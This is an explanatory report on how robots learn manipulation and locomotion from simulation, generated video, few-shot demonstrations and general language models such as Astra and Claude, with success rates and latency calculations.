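### From Dactyl to a cube that keeps turning

In 2018, OpenAI showed that a policy trained in simulation could control a real five-fingered robot hand to turn a block. The system, Dactyl, relied on heavy domain randomisation, and in 2019 OpenAI extended the approach to solving a Rubik's Cube with one hand. Each policy, however, was specialised for one object.

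The ByteDance policy is also a specialist, but it shows how much touch can contribute. Its simulator puts 120 virtual sensors on each fingertip, measures how far each sensor has sunk into the object and multiplies that depth by a constant, as if the rubber were a spring. The policy repeatedly turns a cube by 90° about one axis. On the real hand, it averaged 25.1 consecutive turns over ten trials, which implies about 96% success per turn. The trials ranged from 8 to 55 turns.

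Without touch readings, the average fell to 1.1. Testing Brooks's argument about touch requires this kind of comparison, and the result supports him for work inside the hand. It doesn't show what a camera could have contributed, because the policy had no camera images and got the cube's orientation from a motion sensor inside the cube.

The way the team represented the cube's orientation also affected the result, though this choice has nothing to do with physics. When they used quaternions, a common system in which two different sets of numbers represent the same orientation, the average dropped to 2.9 turns.

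### Opening doors without real practice

Doors combine walking with handling, because the robot has to turn a handle and stay balanced as the door pushes back. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid for this in three stages:

1. A "teacher" policy learned by trial and error, with access to information that only the simulator could supply, such as the exact position of the door.
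2. A "student" policy learned to copy the teacher using only camera images and the robot's sense of its own joints and motion.
3. The student practised by itself, scored mainly on whether it got through the door. It learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had never needed to do.

The teacher at first learned to avoid the handle, because it lost points for clumsy grasps. The team fixed this by saving the state of the simulation whenever a robot reached a new stage, then starting some later attempts from those saved states. Training failed without them. Nobody can reset a real robot and door to the middle of an attempt with the same precision.

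The robot succeeded in 83% of attempts on real doors it had not encountered before. Expert teleoperators using the same robot succeeded in 80% and beginners in 60%, and both groups took longer. The operators struggled to judge the force of the doors' springs because their equipment didn't let them feel it. Their demonstrations would therefore have been flawed training data for this task, even if collecting them had cost nothing.

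Varied appearance mattered as much as varied physics. In apparently simulated tests on unfamiliar doors, policies trained with plain grey surfaces succeeded 5–20% of the time, depending on the type of door. Policies trained with the full range of materials and lighting succeeded 81–86% of the time.

Modelling the actual door can improve reliability further. In *Video2DoorTraversal*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed each door in a simulator from a single video. An AI agent wrote a door-opening program and revised it after failed simulated attempts, and its successful runs became training demonstrations. A robot with wheeled legs succeeded 96.57% of the time on five real doors, and 80.95% on similar doors it had not seen. This method could suit a factory with a few fixed doors, but a robot that visits many buildings would need the broader approach.

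### Simulated demonstrations for picking things up

Simulation can also produce demonstrations without trial and error. For *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers at the non-profit institute Ai2 wrote programs that calculate how to grasp and move simulated objects. Because the simulator gives the programs every object's position, they could generate 1.7 million successful demonstrations across a large collection of virtual homes.

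The resulting policy, MolmoBot, was never trained on real robot data. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials in four settings. π0.5, adapted to the same type of arm using real recordings, had a success rate of 39.2%.

MolmoBot's lead is only partly due to its training data, although the paper credits the data. The researchers also trained a model with π0's architecture on the simulated data, and it reached 46.5%. It clearly beat the original π0, which was trained on real recordings, so the simulated data was valuable. But MolmoBot did far better with much the same data, which suggests that most of its lead over π0.5 came from its design and training method.

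More demonstrations improved MolmoBot's real-world performance, but adding more virtual homes had little effect. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that new places matter most. However, even the smallest set of homes may have been varied enough, because each home had several rooms and the simulator varied the lighting and textures. The real-world tests in this experiment also used only 30 attempts per version, too few to detect small differences.

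Other results are much weaker. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five existing models on its own simulated data and tested them on four real tasks. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 25% of attempts on average. It put a banana on a plate in four of ten attempts and hung a mug on a rack in one of ten. So despite MolmoBot's result, a large set of simulated demonstrations won't necessarily transfer to real robots. MolmoBot also worked only with rigid or hinged objects, and its separate door-opening policy opened real doors in two of nine trials, though hardware faults affected the tests.

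### Replacing real data or multiplying it

Simulation has largely replaced real-world practice for teaching robots to balance, and MolmoBot suggests that simulation can also replace many recordings of robots moving rigid objects. For other tasks, it mostly multiplies demonstrations that people have given. NVIDIA's *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* describes a process in which a person wearing a headset teleoperates a simulated robot, and software then generates many variations of each recording.

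NVIDIA made 780,000 simulated recordings this way in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations. Adding them to real data improved the performance of GR00T N1, its model for humanoids, by 40% over real data alone. If that is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%.

The variations can put a cup in new positions, but they don't add information missing from both the simulator and the original demonstrations. If the simulated cup is less slippery than a real one, all 780,000 recordings contain that error. According to *MolmoB0T*, reliable deployment will likely also require real data, including the robot's own failures and people's corrections.

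The robotics company Skild AI argues for relying on simulation in *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025). It says that robots need trillions of examples and that real-world collection can't supply them soon. Skild pretrains one model for many robot bodies on large-scale simulation and internet video, then adapts it with a smaller amount of real data for each customer.

Skild says that collecting 100 trillion examples would take years even if everyone on Earth took part. That is about 12,000 examples per person, which would take less than four weeks at the Wuhan training centre's rate of 500 a day. Skild is right that no real workforce could collect nearly that many, but it hasn't shown that robots need trillions of examples.

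Skild gave no success rates with this argument. In a later demonstration, a Skild robot put earbuds into their charging case, but Rivière and Denain judged it at least three times slower than a person and found no evidence that the skill transferred to other objects. Skild, the company most committed to simulation, has since added real data to its training, from teleoperation and, where customers permit it, from working robots. NVIDIA describes its model assembling computer hardware with Foxconn, where a robot fits two parts and fastens 16 screws.

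### Predicting what the camera would see

A video world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will look next, given an instruction or a robot's movements. It learns how cloth bends from video of real towels, so developers don't have to write equations to simulate it. The model outputs only video, so developers add an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the movement between two frames.

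Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DREAMGEN*, describe how NVIDIA turns such video into training data:

1. They fine-tune a video model on recordings of a robot, so that it learns how that robot looks and moves.
2. They give it a photograph of a scene and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot doing the task.
3. An inverse dynamics model estimates the robot's movements throughout the video.
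4. They train a policy on the video and the estimated movements.

Adding generated video to only 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task raised average success on four humanoid tasks from 37% to 46.4%. On two other types of robot, average success rose from 23% to 37% and from 21% to 45.5%. The tasks included folding towels and wiping up liquid, which are hard to simulate.

More surprisingly, training on generated video improved a humanoid's performance on tasks that nobody had demonstrated on it. Jang and colleagues started with 2,884 recordings, all made in one place, of the robot picking things up and putting them down. A policy trained only on these averaged 11.2% on 14 new behaviours, mostly from partial credit for steps such as lifting a bottle. After training on generated video of the new behaviours, the robot averaged 43.2%, with results ranging from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for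 closing a lunchbox. In unfamiliar places, the average rose from 0% to 28.5%.

The generated video therefore multiplied the robot recordings and also added knowledge of how people water flowers or open laptops, which the video model had presumably learned from the internet. Someone still had to photograph each new scene, and the tasks were fairly simple.

Generating data also replaces human labour with a lot of computing. One set of 240,000 samples took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per sample. In simulated tests, success rose by a similar amount each time the quantity of generated data doubled, so each further gain requires twice as much new data as the last. NVIDIA's *R²D²* reports that the company developed GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours using DreamGen data, compared with months of manual collection.

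### 1X's robot acts out a generated video

1X (2026) uses generated video to control NEO directly. Its world model is a 14-billion-parameter video model pretrained on web video, then trained on 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of robot data. Given a camera image and an instruction, it generates a five-second video of NEO doing the task. An inverse dynamics model, trained on 400 hours of NEO's movements, converts the video into motor commands.

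Almost all of the 70 hours show picking and placing, yet NEO also managed some two-handed tasks and new movements. 1X thinks NEO's humanlike body helps, because the robot can usually make the movements seen in human video. NEO struggled with pouring and drawing.

Speed is a serious limitation. NEO waits 12 seconds before it moves, 11 to generate the video and one to extract the movements, and then moves for five seconds without reacting to new images.

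The videos also sometimes show NEO grasping an object when the real hand stops short or reaches too far, because the model gets depth wrong. Generating eight videos and choosing the best raised the success rate for pulling out a tissue from 30% to 45%. 1X doesn't give the number of attempts for this comparison. If there were 20 with each method, the gain would be three extra successes, which could easily be chance.

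Pai, Achenbach and colleagues combine a pretrained video model with a network that learns the robot's movements. They report that the resulting policy needs a tenth as much robot data as a VLA. That would fit the idea that a model learns how objects move from video and so has less to learn from robot data.

### When the generated world is wrong

A world model can also test a policy without a robot. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image. One version from 1X also predicts how likely the task is to succeed. The company uses it to compare policies, sometimes starting from situations in which an earlier policy failed, and reports that the predictions correlate with the results of real trials. This could save many hours of robot time, although *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) still treats tests on hardware as the gold standard.

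Generated video used for training must show the correct results of a robot's actions as well as look realistic. Suppose a gripper closes just beside a glass, but the video shows the glass rising with it. The policy then moves on to pouring as if the grasp had succeeded. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) points out that such an error changes both the predicted result and the policy's next action. These errors can build up quickly. If each generated second had a 98% chance of staying accurate, a 30-second task would stay accurate throughout only about 55% of the time.

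Training a policy inside a generated world is riskier than testing it there. If the gripper narrowly misses a glass but the world model shows the glass rising anyway, reinforcement learning will reward the miss and make it more common, just as it rewards a pinch that relies on unrealistic friction. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that small errors can lead to unstable training and inconsistent rankings of policies. It proposes letting robots play with objects on their own and training the world model on the results, so that the training data includes many kinds of contact.

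Developers can also filter the generated data. *VeriTouch* (2026) describes EVA, an earlier system that rewards a video model for generating movements that are smooth and within the robot's speed limits. This can rule out impossible arm movements, but it can't catch a video in which the fingers press too lightly to hold a glass and the glass stays up anyway, because force isn't visible on video. *VeriTouch* therefore generates touch readings along with the images and screens both before extracting movements for training.

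## Learning a new task from a few examples

Teleoperation, human video and simulation all add to a stock of data that one model can use for many tasks. Developers usually also need demonstrations of each new task. If pretraining takes *P* hours of data and each of *n* tasks takes another *d* hours, the total is

*P* + *nd*

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* puts *d* at tens to hundreds of hours for a moderately complex task that a robot must do robustly. At 100 hours each, 1,000 tasks would need 100,000 hours of data, which the 1,000 teleoperators in the earlier calculation could record in under a month. Knowing the tasks in advance is harder. Someone who buys an unusual coffee machine can't wait for a team to record 100 hours of coffee-making.

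Skild also argues that with enough task data, a policy trained from scratch can match a pretrained one. It therefore sees reducing *d* as the main purpose of pretraining.

### Under nine hours for a sock

Physical Intelligence's December 2025 attempt at Holson's household challenges, described in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), provides a baseline. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the successor to π0.5, on each challenge. Most challenges required under nine hours of data, and turning a sock inside out required about eight. The resulting policies had the 52% average success rate mentioned earlier and completed 72% of each task on average.

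The company also fine-tuned a vision-language model with no robot pretraining. It never succeeded and averaged 9% progress, so a few hours of data were useful only to a model that had already learned from other robot tasks.

Some failures were unrelated to data. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which the challenge's rules prohibited.

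At six usable hours a day, nine hours of recording takes one operator a day and a half. That would be little effort for a factory job that lasts a year, but a lot for a chore that comes up once.

### A demonstration in GEN-1.5's memory

In-context learning means doing a new task from examples placed in the model's input, without changing its weights. A chatbot does this when a user pastes in one correctly formatted address and asks for the rest of a list in the same style. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot model that can do something similar with movements:

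1. A person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. A recording of the robot itself also works.
2. The camera images, other sensor readings and movements go into the model's context window, which holds 30 seconds.
3. The robot's own latest observations fill the remaining 18 to 27 seconds and keep updating as it works.
4. The model generates movements for the robot, at 100 targets a second, that carry out the task it has inferred from the demonstration.

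Generalist didn't train GEN-1.5 to learn new tasks from a few examples. It pretrained the model for over eight months on continuous stretches of recorded work, which never jumped from one recording to another. One of Generalist's hypotheses is that the model may have learned to spot and continue patterns because physical work is repetitive. For example, someone who has just closed one box often closes the next in the same way.

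The company tested ten short tasks, including twisting the lid off a jar, stacking two cups, unzipping a pencil pouch and folding paper (IoT Tech News, 2026). With one demonstration and no change to the weights, the average success rate was 59% (standard deviation 10 percentage points).

Generalist also tried fine-tuning GEN-1.5 with very few gradient steps, each of which is one round of adjusting a model's weights. Earlier robot models often needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. GEN-1.5 averaged 83% after ten steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. On one task kept out of training, it reached 66.5% after a single step on one minute of data.

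Opening a pouch is much easier than making a peanut butter sandwich, so the difference between five minutes and nine hours doesn't show a hundredfold improvement.

The robot can also combine demonstrations. Given one recording of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row and added the movements needed in between.

A demonstration recorded in a simulator could also prompt the real robot, although GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated data. Errors in the simulated friction may matter less here than when training a policy in simulation, because the simulator only has to show what to do and the model can rely on its real-world pretraining for the contact forces. Generalist says prompting with simulated demonstrations works for some tasks but gives no success rate.

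The most striking examples involve substituting tools, and they come from lightly fine-tuned models rather than in-context learning. The robot was fine-tuned on five minutes of demonstrations of brushing a block into a bowl. When given only a banana, it used the banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of 1,891,392 pretraining scenes and found nothing closely resembling this use of a dustpan. But this search could miss a similar movement made with a different object, such as tipping crumbs off a tray.

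Generalist acknowledges that the tasks are short and simple, the success rates are modest, and skills learned in context are more brittle than fine-tuned ones. The context window also can't hold a demonstration of a long job such as cooking a meal.

### S1 learns from a video of a person

Skild's S1, also from August 2026, takes a video of a person as its prompt and attempts jobs lasting up to ten minutes. Skild pretrained it for this by specifying each task only through a demonstration, which might come from a different room, camera angle or body. The model had to infer the demonstrator's goal and how far the job had progressed.

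The company's examples include potting a plant, cooking a pancake and making pour-over coffee, none of which S1 had trained on. For the plant, the robot began work 11 minutes after someone started recording a demonstration.

Skild AI also compared video prompts with written instructions, using policies with the same design and training data. With 1,000 hours of data, written instructions worked better on familiar tasks, at 53% against 43%. With 100,000 hours, the video policy reached 66% on unfamiliar tasks and the language policy 9%. Skild doesn't say how detailed the instructions were, and a single sentence would be a weak prompt for a job with dozens of steps.

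The 66% is the average success rate for individual steps. When the robot failed, a person stepped in so that it could attempt the rest of the job. If failures were independent, as in the calculation about tidying toys, a robot working without help would finish a ten-step job only 1.6% of the time:

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016

Finishing half of such jobs would require a success rate of about 93% on each step. This is only a rough guide, because the steps in a real job vary in difficulty. Skild hasn't published a success rate for complete jobs, and its videos show that S1 can finish them but not how often.

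Skild had to fine-tune the language policy on about 380 demonstrations of the new task to match one video prompt. With 2,000, the fine-tuned policy reached 86%. A video therefore allows a first attempt with very little data, but collecting more still gives better results.

Skild then tested how closely the robot's surroundings had to match the video. S1 still worked when the team moved objects by 30 cm, turned them by 45° or replaced them with similar ones. Its performance dropped significantly only when the new layout forced the robot to switch arms for half of the movements. S1 seems to adapt a demonstrated plan well but to have more trouble when it needs a different one. However, when the video showed a watering can and the robot had only a cup of water, it used the cup.

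### π0.7 and the air fryer

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, uses neither videos nor recorded movements as prompts. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe prompts that can include:

- the task and the next step, in words
- the desired speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot should make mistakes
- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates

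The scores let the company train on clumsy and failed attempts. Annotators label those recordings as poor, and the model learns to associate clumsy movements with low scores. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes.

In the announcement that accompanied its *π0.7* paper (2026), Physical Intelligence reports asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through steps such as "open the air fryer". The company then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with the human coach. Teaching the task required only spoken instructions, without teleoperation.

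π0.7 can also move skills between robots. Physical Intelligence had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light arms and never on a pair of much heavier industrial arms called UR5e. On those arms, π0.7 folded a shirt successfully 80% of the time. It gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas people teleoperating the small ones often tilted the gripper.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same task on the UR5e arms and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had never folded a shirt with those arms, had no practice beforehand and made only three attempts each, so they would probably have improved with practice. Because they made only 30 attempts in total, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

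Overall, Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60–80% for new tasks and for familiar tasks on a new robot. When neither the task nor the robot is new, they say it is often above 90%.

### Learning a skill or recalling one

Physical Intelligence searched its training data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with footage from a public dataset called DROID. It considered these quite different from the new task of putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Replacing the bottle with a sweet potato is a much smaller step than learning to use an unfamiliar appliance.

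Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too large for them to say definitively which tasks are new. They argue that this matters little in practice, because users care whether the robot does the job, not where the skill came from. That is reasonable for chores that resemble something in the data, but for other tasks, where the skill comes from determines whether a demonstration will help at all.

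According to the survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an example can identify a familiar routine, combine things the robot already knows, or teach an unfamiliar rule. Examples often teach language models less than they seem to. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites evidence that these models rely mostly on the format of the examples and the range of possible answers, and less on which answer goes with which question.

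GEN-1.5's results are consistent with the model identifying or combining familiar skills. Ten gradient steps changed its weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist AI compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The company also chose the test tasks without regard to what was in the pretraining data, so some may have been familiar.

The best controlled evidence comes from *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, an academic study by Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026). They trained a policy on up to 2,000 simulated drawing tasks, then gave it one human demonstration of a new drawing. Its error was 80.7% lower than that of a policy that saw only a picture of the finished drawing. The policy couldn't have guessed the new drawing from a blank board, so it must have taken the shape from the demonstration. It could do this only when the training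 tasks were varied enough, and it kept improving as the number of training drawings rose to about 1,000.

Demonstrations were less reliable than written instructions when the training data had little variety. The team trained another policy on only three ways to fold part of a sweater. It produced the right fold in 74 of 75 attempts with written instructions and in 59 of 75 with demonstrations. In 12 of the 16 failures with demonstrations, the robot competently folded the wrong part or switched to another fold halfway through. It could do the folds but couldn't reliably tell which one the demonstration showed.

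π0.7's results also suggest that variety matters. Removing the most varied fifth of its data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

Huang and colleagues propose first changing only the demonstration and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes appropriately. This check matters for GEN-1.5 because a robot facing a closed jar might twist off the lid without any demonstration. Generalist doesn't report how often that happens. π0.7 passed a similar check with instructions in words. When asked, it could put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tub, the reverse of what its training data showed.

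A stricter test could use a puzzle box built after the training data was collected. The box would open only if someone pressed one corner of the lid while sliding the lid left. A second box would look identical but need a slide to the right. Testers would show the robot a demonstration for the box it had to open, a demonstration for the other box, or no demonstration. If the robot followed whichever demonstration it saw and failed without one, it would have learned the rule from the example.

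Even then, pressing and sliding would be familiar movements. Patel and colleagues note that their tabletop tasks only recombined known skills, and they call for a benchmark of entirely new movements. Researchers could build one by removing every recording of, say, twisting from the pretraining data, retraining the model and then demonstrating a twist. Skild says flipping a pancake was a new movement for S1, but it hasn't published a search of its training data for similar movements.

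Outside groups have tested π0.5, but none appears to have repeated the main experiments with GEN-1.5, S1 or π0.7. In a small-scale study, Patel and colleagues reproduced the link between task variety and in-context learning, and released their code and data. *ContextFlow* (2026), also a small-scale study, collected 1,318 demonstrations on a two-armed robot. Its in-context policy matched fine-tuned VLAs on arrangements not in its training data, though new arrangements are an easier test than new tasks.

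## General language models as robot controllers

The models in the previous section could learn from a prompt because their developers had already trained them on robot data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose models built mainly for text, images and software, yet both can now move a robot arm. If they become good enough at it, developers may need to collect much less robot data.

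### How a chatbot moves an arm

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, connected Astra to robot arms through a small set of software tools. One cycle works like this:

1. The model receives the instruction, camera images and the current position of the gripper.
2. It reasons about what to do next, such as lowering the open gripper over a cup.
3. It outputs a change in the gripper's position in metres, a rotation, and a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the gripper opens.
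4. A conventional program calculates the joint angles and moves the arm in small steps.
5. The model receives new images and any remaining position error, then chooses another movement.

The target position is the starting position plus the change:

*p*_goal = *p*_start + Δ*p*

Suppose the gripper is at (0.40, 0.10, 0.30), measured in metres forward, sideways and up, and the cup is 5 cm further forward and 20 cm lower. The model should output (0.05, 0, −0.20), which sends the gripper to (0.45, 0.10, 0.10). The model has to estimate those distances from the images, but it doesn't need to calculate the joint angles. The program rejects movements that the joints can't make, though the arm may still hit an obstacle or the grasp may fail.

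There are other ways to connect a language model to a robot:

| Connection | What the language model outputs | What turns it into movement |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper commands | The next gripper position | A solver that calculates joint angles |
| Code | A program for the task | Ready-made functions and a solver |
| Motor control | An angle or torque for each joint | The motors |
| Supervision | A subtask, or a choice between proposed movements | A trained policy |

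Supervision is the oldest of these approaches. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces it to Google's SayCan, released in April 2022. SayCan's language model could break "clean up a spill" into steps such as finding a rag, but other software had to make the robot pick up the rag.

### Claude at different levels of control

In July 2026, before Astra's release, Anthropic published tests of several Claude models and some rival models. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that how a model was connected to the robot mattered as much as which model was used.

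Motor control of a humanoid was the hardest task. No model could make a simulated Unitree G1 stand up from the floor, even by writing a program to control its 29 joints. The models also attempted kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, by sending commands to a gripper. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, and many never succeeded. The simulator paused while the models computed, so slow responses can't explain these failures.

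The models did far better when they supervised a VLA, but the combination still performed worse than the VLA alone. Earlier Claude models interfered and lost most of the VLA's ability, while the best recent ones preserved most of it. On tasks the VLA couldn't do alone, the strongest supervisors improved the results.

### Writing programs instead of copying demonstrations

The CaP-X study, by Nvidia and three American universities, tested how well twelve models could write programs to control robots in seven tasks, from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms. The models included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, and open models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*. None of the twelve matched the reliability of a human-written program in a single attempt.

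The models' success depended heavily on which functions they were given. When they had a ready-made command for grasping and lifting an object, they only had to put commands in the right order. Without it, they had to write code to find the object in the image, process the depth readings, plan a grasp and calculate the joint angles, and they succeeded much less often.

Putting camera images directly into the prompt made the results worse. Having a second model describe the scene in text and report any changes after each step worked better. The researchers also generated nine candidate programs at a time and saved useful functions from successful runs. With these additions, the system matched or beat human-written code on four of the seven tasks. On a separate benchmark, it did about as well as π0.5 when objects had moved and better when the instructions were reworded.

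In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) avoided the vision problem by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the exact positions of simulated objects. The model could revise its program after each failure. It eventually solved 84.9%, 85.7% and 96% of the tasks on three benchmarks, approaching the success rates of VLAs trained with up to 100 demonstrations per task. But it never managed to insert a peg into a hole, and poor vision can't have been the cause because it had the exact positions.

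### Astra's first month with robots

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and, in *GPT-6 Astra*, presented it as a model for computer use, software, science and professional work. The following week Thijs Simonian, from OpenAI's robotics team, connected it to an arm that costs about $150 and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Williams calls the fifth attempt astonishingly good. 徐 (2026) counts only four attempts in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, a survey of the Astra tests, and explains that the model reviewed the camera recordings after each painting and adjusted the position and pressure of its strokes. Painting suits a slow controller because the paper stays still and a crooked line doesn't ruin the next attempt.

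机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to Astra, which then did the task with a robot arm on its first try. This resembles GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one demonstration, but Astra did it without months of pretraining on robot recordings. A single success doesn't show how often this would work.

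Robocurve, a robot-testing start-up backed by Y Combinator, repeated its tests. It gave Astra three camera views and had it send gripper commands to a pair of real arms. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 managed eight. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20 attempts. It often gripped the piece by its knob and carried it to the slot, but then failed to insert it.

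Astra could sometimes overcome a physical obstacle by reasoning about it. Huazhe Xu's team at Tsinghua University split the end of a flower stem so that it would catch on the mouth of a bottle. Xu reports that Astra pinched the two halves together before pushing the stem in.

GPT-6-Astra did much worse with robot hands than with grippers. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), grasping code that Astra wrote for a real robot hand failed to pick up a soft toy, even after the model had summarised its failures and a person had given it a hint. The same robot picked up the toy every time when it ran scripts written by people, so the hand was capable of the grasp and the missing knowledge didn't have to come from a large dataset.

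### Astra against specialised robot models

Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, ahead of robot models such as π0.5 and Ai2's MolmoAct2. The benchmark is hard, so a model can lead it with a low success rate. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Astra succeeded in only 26.92% of attempts on RoboDojo, compared with 76.0% on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. On real robots it succeeded 40% of the time. It was reliable at basic picking and placing but failed some of the more constrained tasks completely.

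Nvidia found a larger lead on another simulated benchmark. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that an agent running Astra scored 74.8%, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models. An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, so the lead may not be due to Astra alone.

Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research team in November. At the start of the year, those researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora. OpenAI says it changed course because Astra and its other general models could be applied directly to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, thinks OpenAI now sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". The company was also under pressure to cut costs, so its decision is only weak evidence that general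 models can control robots.

Russ Tedrake, who argued for the value of scale in the Atlanta debate, replied that robotics companies working in factories gather physical data specific to each site, which general datasets can't reproduce. Other researchers disagree about how much general models will be able to do. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run onboard a robot, which might lose its internet connection. In an informal survey of more than 100 researchers at a robotics conference, about a third said robotics research was over, according to 徐. The largest group regarded language models as useful tools.

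### Newer models struggle to load a dishwasher

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) gave newer models control of a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could save notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different layouts.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, with 43 successes, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7, with 41. Astra earned perfect scores for playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor.

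The last of these suggests that general models can do some assembly, at least with practice and in simulation. But across all the models, the robots put a dish in the dishwasher rack in only five of 90 single-dish attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Figure's Helix 02, which did learn from robot data, reloaded a real dishwasher in its demonstration.

### Ten milliseconds

A policy that sends commands at 100 Hz has to produce one every 10 milliseconds. Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too* describes a specialised model that works at this rate while copying small Lego structures, which requires sub-millimetre precision. Nvidia measured an average of 18.56 seconds for each of Astra's decisions when it generated movements directly, according to 徐. The difference is a factor of 1,856:

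18.56 ÷ 0.01 = 1,856

If each decision moves the arm for one second and the robot then waits for the next decision, the arm moves for one second in every 19.56, or about 5% of the time. 徐 notes that people often have to play videos of Astra at 16 or 32 times normal speed to make them watchable. In one test, putting a pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost $55.

Predicting many movements at once helps Astra less than it helps π0. To keep the robot moving while the model computes, Astra would have to output 1,856 commands at a time, and the robot would carry them out for 18.56 seconds without a new decision. π0 goes only half a second between images. If a glass slipped from the gripper just after Astra received an image, it would lie on the floor for about 18 seconds before the model's next batch of commands.

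Walking leaves a model even less time to respond. In a simulation described by 机器之心, Astra set the joint angles of a four-legged robot at 50 commands per simulated second. Five seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, with the simulator paused for each call. At 18.56 seconds a call, that would take about 77 minutes. A real robot would fall over while waiting for the first call to finish.

The speed Astra needs depends on its job. It would have to be about 19 times faster to choose a new gripper position once a second. That could be enough for tidying a table, where objects stay put between decisions. Catching a slip would still require a response within milliseconds, and the round trip to a remote data centre alone can take 10 milliseconds. 数智前线, the outlet that published 徐's article, compares Astra's delay with the 37 seconds a robot has to load a part on a BMW production line. Astra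 could make about two decisions in that time.

### Letting a trained policy do the fast work

A natural solution is to let the language model plan while a smaller policy controls the movements. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* describes a model meant for planning, which can direct VLAs and check whether they have succeeded.

However, success depends on how Astra and the VLA divide the work. 徐 reports a test by the AI company SenseTime and others in which Astra gave the VLA one subtask at a time, and the robot succeeded in only 5.83% of attempts. When Astra instead vetted four movements proposed by the VLA, the success rate rose to 25.83% without any new robot data or training.

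Vetting works when the policy sometimes proposes a good movement but doesn't reliably choose it. If each proposal had an independent 30% chance of being good, at least one of four would be good 76% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 0.76

The supervisor still has to recognise a movement that would work. It can't help if the policy never proposes one, which may be why most attempts still failed. Vetting the proposals is also slow and expensive. In an Nvidia test, it used about 11 million tokens and cost $17.72 per attempt.

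*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) also found that combining Astra with a learned policy often improved overall results in manipulation. Astra could, for instance, set up the conditions for the policy's next action without planning the whole movement. But the combination sometimes failed on cases the policy had completed alone, as Berman and colleagues found with Claude. When Astra directly controlled a hand to turn objects in its fingers, it did worse than policies trained for that task by reinforcement learning.

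### Rebuilding a real scene in a simulator

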